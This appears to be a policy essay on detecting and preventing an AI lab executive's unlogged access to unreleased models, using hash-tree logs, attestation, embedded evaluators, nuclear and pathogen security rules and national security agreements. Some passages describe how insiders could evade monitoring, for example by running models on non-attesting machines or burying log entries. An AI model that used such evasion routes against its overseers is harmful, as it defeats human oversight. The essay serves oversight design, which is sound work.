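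| Step | What the lab hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each of the eight entries | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H |
| 2 | A with B, C with D, E with F, G with H | AB, CD, EF, GH |
| 3 | AB with CD, EF with GH | ABCD, EFGH |
| 4 | ABCD with EFGH | The root |

The root is a single short string that depends on every character of all eight entries.

Suppose a director has the root and somebody shows her the sixth entry. She can check that it belongs to the log without seeing the other seven. The lab gives her the hashes E, GH and ABCD. She hashes the entry to get F, hashes E with F to get EF, hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, and hashes ABCD with EFGH. If the result matches her root, the log contains the entry exactly as she sees it. This check is called an inclusion proof, and the lab has to supply one hash for each level she climbs. A tree with eight entries has three levels above the bottom row,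 because 2³ = 8. A log with a million entries would need only 20 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that the lab hasn't altered or removed any entry that was in the log at an earlier date. Say the director also kept the root from when the log had six entries, which the lab computed by hashing ABCD with EF. The lab now gives her ABCD, EF and GH. She hashes ABCD with EF and compares the result with the old root. Then she hashes EF with GH to get EFGH, hashes ABCD with that, and compares the result with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions. If an administrator had reworded the sixth entry in the meantime, F and EF would have changed, and the lab couldn't produce hashes that matched both roots.

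This only works if an outsider has kept the old root. If the lab has the only copy, it can rewrite the sixth entry, recompute everything above it and present a consistent tree. A root is short enough to email to trustees, a regulator and a newspaper every evening. Having several recipients is better because they could compare roots and catch the lab showing one version of the log to its safety committee and another to the regulator.

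Not every recipient needs to read the entries. A newspaper could hold the roots while only the safety committee sees the text. But the lab should add a random string to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who received the hash of a short entry could guess the wording and check the guess by hashing it.

### How website certificates got a public log

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, which states that the site belongs to the bank. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google's sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. Certificate authorities had no duty to tell a site's owner when they issued a certificate for the site. Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency,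 a system of public, append-only logs of certificates.

Anyone can monitor these logs. A person who has a log's signed receipt for a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof, and the IETF treats failure to provide one as evidence that the log isn't working correctly. Log operators have usually promised to add a new certificate within 24 hours.

In 2015, Google used the logs to discover a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Employees at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during a test. Symantec dismissed them, and Google required the company to log all its new certificates. After further problems, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

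That case resembles the problem at an AI lab because the employees had legitimate access to the system they misused. But Google could recognise a certificate that shouldn't exist because it knew which ones it had requested. Browsers such as Chrome also now reject public certificates without evidence of logging, so an authority gains nothing by leaving one out of the log.

An AI lab's log would have neither advantage by default. The hash tree proves that nobody has altered the recorded entries, but not that the lab recorded every change. If an administrator creates the three accounts without writing an entry, every proof is still valid.

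Outsiders could look for gaps by comparing the log with other records. If the chips running an unreleased model worked for 10,000 hours and the logged sessions account for only 8,000, somebody used the other 2,000 hours without a logged session. This comparison would probably miss three people typing questions, because their use would be smaller than the ordinary errors in the figures. It would be much more likely to catch someone running thousands of copies of the model for weeks, which is closer to what a coup would need.

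A more thorough solution would copy the browsers by having the lab's identity system ignore any new permission that lacks an inclusion proof, so an unlogged exemption would have no effect. However, the lab's administrators run the identity system and could remove the check, so outsiders also need evidence of which software the lab is running.

### Proving which software is running

Hardware attestation can provide some of that evidence. A chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the computer starts, it hashes the software it loads, and the chip signs the hash. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, then compare the hash with that of the software the company claims to run. She learns little from a match unless someone has also examined the software.

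Apple combined the two in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the software images its servers run so that researchers can inspect them, and records their hashes in an append-only log. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that attests to running software whose hash is in the log. Apple also left out the remote login tools that administrators normally use to access a running server. An Apple executive who wanted to copy users' requests would need new server software, and iPhones wouldn't send requests to servers running it until Apple had added its hash to the log. The executive could in theory change the iPhone's software too, but researchers examine that closely.

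AI companies have adopted this mostly to protect customers' data. Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google built one for some features on its Pixel phones. OpenAI argued in 2024 that AI chips should have comparable protections, so that model weights stay encrypted until they reach the chip. No frontier developer seems to have published the software that controls its own staff's access to unreleased models, or let outsiders verify it.

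Doing this for a research system would be hard because the code changes every day. A lab could start with the much smaller program that decides who may log in and whether the system records the session. Even then, attestation only covers the machines that take part, and the lab might have another copy of the weights on one that doesn't. Splitting the decryption key among outsiders would reduce that risk, but it would also give them the veto that labs are likely to resist.

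### The records that brokers must hand over

American securities law has dealt with a similar problem, since brokers have to keep records that may incriminate their own managers. The SEC's rule 17a-4 used to require brokers who stored these records electronically to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase.

FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a guide from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, explains that the broker also needed an independent third party to promise to give regulators the records promptly if they asked, and to provide access if the firm failed to do so. Managers therefore couldn't keep regulators out just by withholding a password.

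Amendments that took effect in January 2023 relaxed both requirements. A broker may now use an ordinary rewritable system if it permits, in FINRA's words, the "recreation of an original record" after someone alters or erases it. One of the firm's executive officers may also make the promise in place of the third party and, according to the SEC, can appoint up to three specialists to help. Firms had complained that giving an outsider access to their systems was itself a security risk. This objection is reasonable, and it would be stronger at an AI lab.

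The new option may be good enough for brokers, because the SEC can inspect them and punish the officer. At a lab, the officer would report to the chief executive, and there would be no comparable regulator to check the records. A lab would do better with the older version, which uses a third party. The third party could have access only to the log of policy changes, not to the weights, and could promise the attorney general that it would hand over the entries if the lab refused.

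### What an accountant would find

People still need to read a log and look for what is missing. The most common outside check on a company's access controls is a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm prepares under a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained Type 2 reports on products they sell to businesses.

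The accountant might ask for a list of everyone who received access during the period, pick 25 names and check that each has an approval. This could catch an exemption for the chief executive, but the lab decides which systems the report covers and can leave out its research systems. Its staff also prepare the list she picks from. If the lab has changed its internal standard so that three accounts don't need a second approver, she may conclude that the control worked.

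The lab pays its outside auditor and can hire another firm next year. It normally shares her report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential. A hash-tree log would make her work more reliable, because she could pick her sample from entries she could check against root hashes received throughout the year.

### Evaluators with desks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to a more intrusive check, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. They would examine its training processes, report incidents and verify that it follows its safety practices. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that his promises to them included a desk, a badge and a company laptop. Altman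 said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks may arise while only the company is using it. Those risks also depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment. An evaluator who checks that coverage properly would find any accounts that the monitors skip.

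Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information.

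These terms are much better than people had expected after Reuters reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three planned tiers and needs approval to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI announced narrower arrangements of its own. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months there studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Staff from the research lab Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment evaluations (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine one large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

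Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and chooses which staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. This seems right, because an employee can ask any colleague a question.

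Under one of its conditions, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an administrator told Apollo's team about three unlogged accounts, the team could publish that only after OpenAI confirmed it or the team found the accounts itself. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. An executive can misuse a model that behaves perfectly, but Apollo's team studies misbehaving models, so its access may not extend to the identity system.

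Evaluators also have limited time. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A team that stays for months can do better but will still have to choose what to examine.

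### Who can send the outsiders home

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but the lab still chooses its evaluators. METR has traditionally relied on donations and avoided payment from labs for its evaluations, which makes it harder to influence than an accounting firm, but a lab could still revoke its access.

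Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. An excellent claim to test, if a lab were willing to make it, would be that nobody can use its unreleased models without leaving a record.

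A law could stop a lab from dismissing its evaluators. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block dangerous models (The Decoder). By November, he wanted legislation to cover embedded evaluators too (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

The voluntary White House accord of September 29, 2026 includes internal technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. OpenAI presents its new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

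The accord's auditor is supposed to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But the company's leaders decide what is intended, so if the chief executive has ordered the monitoring system to skip three accounts, a system that skips them is operating as intended. A good auditor would still tell the board committee about the exemption, but the quoted wording doesn't clearly require it.

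| Outsider | What it may see | Whom it may tell | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 accountant | Systems the company includes | The company, which shares the report with customers | The company | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with some exclusions | The public, subject to narrow redactions | Unclear | Presumably Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, data, monitoring records and staff | The public, subject to redactions and limits on using staff conversations | Unclear | It ends after four months unless OpenAI extends it |
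| Auditor under the accord | Whatever the company agrees to | The board committee | Presumably the company | Presumably the company |

### The ninth entry

Suppose a lab has built the whole system. Its identity software attests to outsiders that it accepts only logged changes, and every evening the lab sends the new entries and root to its safety committee and to an embedded evaluator. The chief executive orders the exemption for himself and two colleagues, and the log records this as its ninth entry. By the next morning, the committee and the evaluator can read the names on the three accounts and see that logging is off.

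Tamper-evident records and outside checks can't stop a lab leader from rewriting a policy, and nobody will ever know what the leader did on the first day. But the committee can call a meeting that week, long before SB 53 would require the lab to publish anything.

A leader might try to hide the log entry for a policy change among thousands of routine ones, or have the administrator describe it as "changes to group 14". The lab can prevent this with fairly little effort by having the software write the entries, record the actual settings, and flag every change that removes a log or an approver.

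A leader planning a coup would avoid creating the ninth entry by having someone run the model on a machine that doesn't produce attestations, and the log would look normal. The outsiders' best chance of detecting this would be to notice the missing chip-hours or a large data transfer, and they might need weeks to be sure of what they had found.

No lab is known to have such a log, so detecting the accounts in the test case currently depends on the evaluators. At OpenAI, Apollo's team will study how models behave in internal use, but the three accounts would produce no usage records to examine. At Anthropic, METR could ask for a list of every account exempt from monitoring and publish what it found, though the people preparing the list would work for the chief executive. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. If Anthropic agrees, the administrator who created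 the accounts could tell an on-site evaluator who doesn't work for her boss.

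## Security plans that need a regulator's approval to weaken

A company that runs an American nuclear power plant can add guards whenever it likes, but it needs federal permission before removing any if that would make its security plan less effective. Under this kind of graded amendment rule, the holder of a dangerous asset can strengthen security alone but needs outside consent to weaken it. A regulator with this power over an AI lab could stop the chief executive from loosening an access rule, whereas an evaluator working inside the lab can report the change after it is made.

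The first argument for such a rule is that a company that weakens its security doesn't bear all of the added risk. A utility that employs fewer guards keeps the savings, while people who live near the plant bear much of the danger. An AI company that drops a second approver is in a similar position. The rule also rarely delays urgent changes, because most of them tighten security and so don't need approval. And because it applies to every licensed company, an executive can keep a slow control without losing ground to a domestic competitor that drops it.

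A regulator can also raise the level of security that companies must maintain. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, ordered plants to improve their security. According to the Federal Register (2009), the changes included more patrols, guard posts and physical barriers, and the NRC finished approving the revised plans in October 2004. After that, a plant could drop the extra patrols without the NRC's approval only if it could show that its plan would be no weaker.

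### How a plant changes its plan

Each nuclear power plant must have approved plans for physical security, guard training, its response to an attack, and cyber security. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* uses the design basis threat, an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, as the standard for these plans. The plant must also have a programme to guard against insiders, which includes checking that people with unescorted access remain trustworthy.

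Section 50.54(p), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, governs changes to these plans:

1. The company decides whether the proposed change would decrease the plan's effectiveness.
2. If it would, the company applies to the NRC to amend its licence, and waits.
3. If it wouldn't, the company can make the change immediately.
4. It keeps a record of any change it made without approval for three years, and sends the NRC a description within two months.

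The weak point is the first step, because the company itself decides whether its change weakens the plan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1995) tried to clarify the test for this in a letter to plants. The original test was whether the plan's overall effectiveness decreased. Under the clarified test, a change passes if it doesn't reduce the ability of the plant's protection system and security organisation to do their job.

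A test of overall security allows trade-offs. A plant might remove a patrol, install a better camera and argue that the camera makes up for the lost patrol, which may be sensible for guarding a fence. But at an AI lab, a chief executive could stop logging his own sessions, buy better protection against foreign hackers and claim that overall security had improved.

The NRC handles emergency plans more carefully. A company that changes its emergency plan without approval must first complete an analysis showing that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness, then report the change within 30 days. The regulation defines a reduction in effectiveness as a change that makes the company less able to perform an emergency function. This definition is easier to apply than a general judgment about effectiveness, and inspectors can challenge the documented analysis.

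The same basic design also applies beyond existing reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Change to physical security and safeguards contingency plans* applies it to stores of spent fuel, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* repeats it in the 2026 rules for new reactors. The Code's *Changes to security practices and procedures* is stricter and generally requires facilities that hold classified information to get prior approval for any change to their security procedures and controls, including an improvement.

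A rule for one former government uranium enrichment business adds an internal check. According to FindLaw, the company could change its plant without the NRC's approval only if it wrote a safety analysis, responsible managers authorised the change, a safety review committee approved it, and the change didn't make the security programme less effective. An AI lab could use the same combination for changes it considers harmless, so that a second group would have to agree that they are harmless.

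Each plant carries out its approved plans through implementing procedures, which specify who does what. These resemble an AI lab's internal standard. The plant's security chief approves revisions to the procedures, and the plant doesn't have to submit them to the NRC, although inspectors may read them. Revisions must still meet federal requirements. But if an approved plan gives little detail about a control, the security chief can weaken the procedure for it without contradicting anything the NRC has approved.

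### Departures in an emergency

A plant may need to unlock a security gate during a fire before the regulator can respond. Section 50.54(x) therefore lets a plant depart from its licence conditions if it must act immediately to protect public health and safety, and no adequate action within the conditions is apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, a supervisor who has passed federal examinations, must approve the departure beforehand. At a plant that has shut down permanently, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead.

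Section 73.55(p) applies this exception to security measures. It adds a second exception for severe weather that would endanger guards who stayed at their posts. The plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit and report the suspension.

The difficulty for an AI lab is who may declare the emergency. The senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who can do so. An NRC notice, reproduced in vLex's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, explains that someone with greater authority could also make the decision. At a lab, the same rule would let a chief executive approve an emergency departure that benefits himself.

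A nuclear plant can't even change who approves emergency suspensions of its security measures without the regulator's permission. When the Crystal River plant in Florida closed, its owner wanted to remove the requirement that a senior operator approve these suspensions. It asked for an exemption in July 2013, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) published one 17 months later. FirstEnergy, another plant owner, also had to ask the commission for an exemption before certified fuel handlers could approve suspensions at its plants. A 17-month wait would be very difficult for an AI lab.

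### Personal liability and inspection

The NRC can suspend or revoke a plant's licence and take action against individuals. Section 50.5 forbids employees and contractors to engage in deliberate misconduct that causes the company to violate its licence or the rules, or to give the NRC information they know is materially incomplete or inaccurate. An executive who knowingly orders an unapproved change could therefore face consequences himself, whereas under California's SB 53 they would fall mostly on the company.

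Section 50.7 of the nuclear rules also gives better protection to the people who would carry out his order. An employee may refuse to take part in an unlawful practice once she has told her employer why she thinks it is unlawful. If the company punishes her, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. Unlike SB 53's whistleblower section, section 50.7 isn't limited to staff with certain safety duties, so it would cover the administrator who edits a list of accounts.

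Inspectors may copy or remove any security record that the rules require a plant to keep. They can also ask a plant to demonstrate that its guards and systems work. The NRC bases resident inspectors at operating plants and runs mock attacks, which federal law requires at least every three years. People independent of the security programme must also review each part of it at least every 24 months. Their report goes to the plant manager and to corporate management at least one level above the people who run the plant, which makes the review a good check on a plant manager but a weaker one on the chief executive.

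### Approving people who handle pathogens

Laboratories that work with anthrax, Ebola and other dangerous pathogens instead follow the select agent rules in part 73 of title 42. These rules give the government much more control over who gets access but less over changes to the security plan.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments* prohibits a laboratory from possessing a listed pathogen without a certificate of registration. The laboratory must name a Responsible Official with the authority to act for it and the duty to ensure that it complies. Before the government approves the registration, the Attorney General assesses the security risk that this person poses, though in practice the FBI does the checking.

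The same assessment covers people who own or control a private laboratory. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this includes majority owners and anyone in a managerial or executive capacity over the pathogens or the people with access to them, so leaders who only supervise still need the background check. Public universities and government agencies are exempt from this part, but their Responsible Official must still be checked.

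Every scientist who will have access also needs individual approval, which lasts at most three years. The laboratory must write a security plan based on the risks at its site, then review it and test it with a drill or exercise at least once a year. It must also record who enters the areas that hold the pathogens, and when. Inspectors may arrive without notice.

Before a laboratory replaces its Responsible Official, changes owners or starts a new kind of work with a pathogen, the Responsible Official must apply to amend the registration. According to FindLaw, the government may require an inspection or documents such as the security plan before it approves the amendment. But the examples of changes that require an amendment don't include revising the security plan. So a laboratory can apparently weaken a part of its plan that exceeds the federal minimum without approval, as long as nothing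 else in its registration changes.

| | Nuclear plant | Pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan | The NRC approves it | The laboratory writes it, and the government can demand to see it |
| Weakening the plan | Needs prior approval | Needs no general approval, but the plan must meet federal minimums |
| Giving a new person access | The plant decides, after federally required checks | The government approves each person |
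| Emergency exception | Plant staff decide, then report | The health secretary decides |
| Length of the exception | Until conditions permit normal security | Generally 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 more |

Penalties for violating the select agent rules can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. The government can also suspend or revoke a registration, and possessing a listed pathogen without one is a crime.

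An AI lab could use parts of both systems. The pathogen rules themselves require a record of each entry, so a laboratory's director can't end the record-keeping by rewriting the laboratory's plan. A similar federal minimum for usage logs would prevent an AI lab from rewriting its own policy to exempt the chief executive. Individual approval would help less against the chief executive, because the leader of a large company would very probably pass a background check. The nuclear rule is better suited to controls beyond the minimum that an executive might later want to remove.

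### How violations came to light

Managers have hidden problems from both sets of regulators. In 2007, Kerry Beal, a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, found colleagues sleeping in the room where they were supposed to be ready for an attack. He said his supervisors at Wackenhut, the security contractor, told him to be a team player. The NRC received a complaint and passed it to Exelon, the plant's owner, which reported that it couldn't confirm the problem. Beal then filmed the sleeping guards, and a New York television station broadcast the video. In 2009 the NRC proposed a $65,000 fine.

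The guards at Peach Bottom could sleep on duty without anyone amending the security plan. At an AI lab, an administrator could likewise turn off a log without changing the approved access plan.

Texas A&M University had a worse record with pathogens. A laboratory worker there caught brucellosis from a select agent in February 2006. The rules required immediate reporting, but the university didn't report the infection until April 2007, after Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, requested university records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended the university's select agent research that summer, and the university agreed in 2008 to pay $1 million.

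The best-known case of people misleading the NRC concerned safety rather than security. In 2001 the commission wanted plants to inspect their reactor lids for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy persuaded it to let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wait until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million. In 2006 FirstEnergy paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the commission.

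The NRC also banned David Geisen, a former engineering manager at Davis-Besse, from the industry for five years. A jury convicted him of concealing information from the government, but an NRC licensing board later lifted the ban because it wasn't convinced that he had known the statements were false. Personal liability for deliberate misconduct depends on proving what someone knew, which is much harder when a chief executive hints at what he wants than when he gives a written order.

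In the first two cases, regulators depended on a guard who used a camera and an activist who requested records. At Davis-Besse, a repair crew noticed the damage during an inspection that the NRC had demanded but let the company postpone. Scandals are a biased sample, because the minor violations that inspectors find every year seldom make the news. Still, these cases suggest that a lab's staff would need a safe way to contact the regulator even if the regulator had good inspectors.

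None of these companies openly asked to weaken its security and was refused. Security plans are confidential, so outsiders can't easily study such refusals or judge how strict the NRC is. The amendment rule may have much of its effect before the NRC is involved, when a manager decides that an application isn't worth the trouble.

### A draft for AI labs

A graded amendment rule for a lab's access policy could read as follows. The deadlines are only illustrative.

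1. The company must have an access plan that the regulator has approved. The plan says who may copy model weights, run unreleased models or alter training, who must approve each kind of access, and what the company records.
2. The company may strengthen the plan at any time. Within five business days, it must send the regulator a description of the change and an analysis showing that the change loosens nothing.
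3. The company may not loosen the plan, or any internal standard or system setting that implements it, without the regulator's prior written consent.
4. A change loosens the plan if it gives anyone more access, or subjects anyone's access to fewer approvals, less monitoring or less complete records. Strengthening another control does not offset this.
5. The company may give access to a person who meets the plan's existing conditions without changing the plan. Any new model or computing system starts under the strictest conditions that the plan sets for comparable ones.
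6. In an emergency, two officers may suspend an approval requirement if they must act immediately to prevent serious harm and no permitted action would be enough. Neither officer may gain access from the suspension. They must notify the regulator within 24 hours, and the suspension ends after 72 hours. They may not suspend logging or allow anyone to copy weights.
7. Nobody may knowingly order, carry out or conceal a breach. Employees may refuse to take part in one and may report it to the regulator, and the company may not punish them for either.

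The approval required by clause 1 addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can write a promise too vague to break. A regulator could reject a plan that merely promised to monitor models "in proportion to risk". It would need to do so when the company first submits the plan, because later changes need approval only if they weaken a control, and a vague plan has no specific control to weaken.

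Clause 3 goes further than the nuclear rule by naming the settings in the identity system, where an exemption takes effect. Requiring an application for every change to a list of accounts could create an unmanageable amount of work, but Clause 5 avoids this for ordinary staff. The lab could hire 50 researchers and give them access the same day, provided they met the conditions and their managers followed the approval process. It would still need the regulator's approval to create a category of user whose sessions leave no record.

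Research would cause harder disputes. Suppose a team wants to build a training system on which detailed logging would slow every job by a fifth. Under the draft, the team would have to start with full logging and apply for an exception. Some of these applications would be reasonable, and the regulator would need staff who could identify them. The lab could file fewer applications by asking for advance approval of whole categories, such as small models with no dangerous abilities.

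The ban on offsetting in clause 4 is also debatable. It would stop a lab from replacing an old control with a better one until the regulator agreed, even if every security engineer at the lab preferred the new one. The overall test at nuclear plants avoids that delay, but it relies on the company to judge what counts as equivalent. That judgment is hard to trust if the person who wants the change can dismiss the people making the assessment.

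The rules would also need to cover cases where the regulator doesn't reply. A nuclear company that wants to reduce the commitments in its quality assurance programme can treat the change as accepted after 60 days without an answer. The same default would suit minor changes at a lab, such as replacing one approved login system with another. Silence should probably count as refusal when a lab wants to remove a log or an approver, because the lab could otherwise submit so many applications that the regulator missed the important one.

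### What such a rule would need

The NRC consents to a change by amending the company's licence, which it can withdraw if the company ignores its decision. American AI labs don't operate under anything like a nuclear licence, and the state laws on frontier AI rely on fines of a few million dollars at most. A new statute could create a licence to train or run the most capable models. It would also have to set out what happens when a lab loses that licence, since switching off a model that hospitals and banks depend on could do a lot of damage. A regulator would need milder options, such as suspending only the lab's right to use unreleased models.

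There is also no threat standard against which to measure a "decrease". RAND's security levels come closest, but they leave out a leader who rewrites the rules. The draft's definition of loosening partly avoids this problem, because anyone can see whether an account has lost its second approver. The regulator would still need a threat standard to decide whether to approve the change. That standard should cover what a chief executive, his security chief and one administrator could do together before anyone else found out.

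The third missing piece is a staff of trained inspectors who can demand records and return the next year even if the lab objects. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the right skills, but the labs invited them, and they mostly study models. An inspector of access rules would need to understand identity systems. The inspector could test one by having an administrator create an unlogged account under supervision, then checking whether an alarm reaches anyone outside the administrator's team. This test would be much cheaper than a mock attack on a reactor.

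Even with all three, a regulator can relax its own requirements. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) proposed relaxing its nuclear security requirements in response to an executive order from President Trump. It estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

### Applying to switch off the logs

Suppose the draft has become law and a chief executive orders the same exemption from logs and approvals for himself and two colleagues. The head of security can no longer permit this by amending the internal standard. The log exemption and the approval exemption both weaken the approved plan, so the lab needs the regulator's consent before the access begins.

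If the chief executive is working on a confidential acquisition, he can apply to the regulator and explain why he wants to restrict who reads the logs. The regulator might agree, but the acquisition may be over by the time it answers. If his only reason for a change is that the second approver is slow, he will probably drop the idea, because he would have to give that reason in writing and his American competitors face the same requirement.

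An AI lab's leader could more easily get around a direct copy of the nuclear rule. His head of security could decide that three trusted executives pose no threat, classify the change as harmless and report it two months later. He could also declare an emergency and, as the highest-ranking person in the company, approve the departure from the security plan himself. Under a copy of the pathogen rules, he and his colleagues would probably pass their background checks, but they would still have to leave a record each time they used the model.

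A lab leader who is planning a coup won't apply for the regulator's consent. He will tell the administrator to create the accounts anyway, and the draft doesn't physically prevent her from doing so. But carrying out the order would break the law, whereas under the lab's own rules she would only be implementing a new policy. She can refuse and report the order to the regulator, which doesn't need to work out whether it is dangerous, because it is unlawful without consent. If she obeys and keeps quiet, the regulator may not find the accounts until an inspector compares the approved plan with the settings.

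## Security terms imposed by national security agreements

The US government already decides who may access sensitive technology at some private companies. It does this by signing contracts with them, without needing a licensing system like the one for nuclear plants. A contract can put a government-approved director on the board, restrict access, and forbid the company to change the restrictions on its own. Companies usually agree in return for permission for a foreign investment or the right to work on classified contracts.

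National security agreements place someone inside the company who owes a duty to the state and must report violations to it. They also take away the company's power to amend certain access rules, so even a chief executive who controls the board can't repeal them. A corporate charter can't do either of these things by itself. Companies have signed such agreements for years, so lawyers drafting one for an AI lab would have plenty of text to copy.

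### Conditions on foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury Department, reviews deals that could give foreigners control of an American business, as well as some smaller investments. If a deal worries the committee, it can negotiate a national security agreement as a condition of letting the deal proceed. The law firm Calfee says that the terms may limit access to the company's data or technology, and that a third party usually checks compliance once a year.

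A national security agreement can bind a founder personally. Mikhail Kokorich, one of the Russian co-founders of the space company Momentus, was a party to Law Insider's *National Security Agreement* (2021) in his individual capacity. The other parties included the company and the Departments of Defense and the Treasury. Momentus announced that its co-founders had sold their entire stakes and that it would appoint a director approved by CFIUS. It chose a former Defense Department executive as security director and named a chief security officer, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Security Vets Victorino Mercado, Karen Plonty Join Momentus’ Leadership Team*. The government ended the agreement after about two and a half years, so these terms can be temporary.

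### What a breach costs

T-Mobile signed a national security agreement in 2018, when it was merging with Sprint and would have a foreign owner. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data. T-Mobile also reported some incidents late, which delayed the committee's investigation. The company blamed technical problems during the merger, which sent information from a few law enforcement requests to the wrong agency. According to its account in Total Telecom, the data never left the law enforcement community.

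CFIUS nevertheless concluded that the violations had harmed national security, and T-Mobile paid $60 million. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that this was the largest penalty in the committee's history and that naming the company broke with past practice. An AI lab under similar terms would have reason to report even accidental access quickly. But the public heard about the penalty three years after the last violation, and the company, not an executive, paid it.

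A smaller case is closer to that of a leader rewriting the rules. In 2024 CFIUS imposed an $8.5 million penalty on a company whose majority shareholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors, including the security director. This left the board's security committee unable to function. The shareholders had disabled the safeguard without changing the access rules, and CFIUS could only penalize the company afterwards.

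CFIUS can also seek a court order or reopen its review of the deal. For lesser violations, it may just send a Determination of Noncompliance Transmittal (DONT) Letter. One company received one after failing to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

### Contractors with foreign owners

A second set of rules applies to companies that need access to classified information. Under 32 CFR 117.11, a company under foreign ownership, control or influence can't get that access until it satisfies the government that it has dealt with the risk. The government can choose from several arrangements, depending on how much power the foreign owner has.

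| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to put anyone on the board | The board certifies every year that the owner can't reach classified information |
| Security control agreement | Entitled to a board seat, but doesn't control the company | At least one cleared American outside director |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The owner keeps a voice on the board but can't have a majority |
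| Voting trust or proxy agreement | Keeps the financial benefits of ownership | Cleared Americans approved by the government vote the owner's shares |

*Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), illustrates the security control agreement with the example of a Danish corporation whose 25% stake lets it appoint a director.

The proxy agreement is the most drastic of these. It takes away a foreign owner's votes even if he owns the whole company, though he may keep a veto over matters such as a merger or the sale of the business. At Meta or xAI, where one man can vote out any director who objects to an order, a proxy agreement would remove that power, but the rule applies only to foreign owners.

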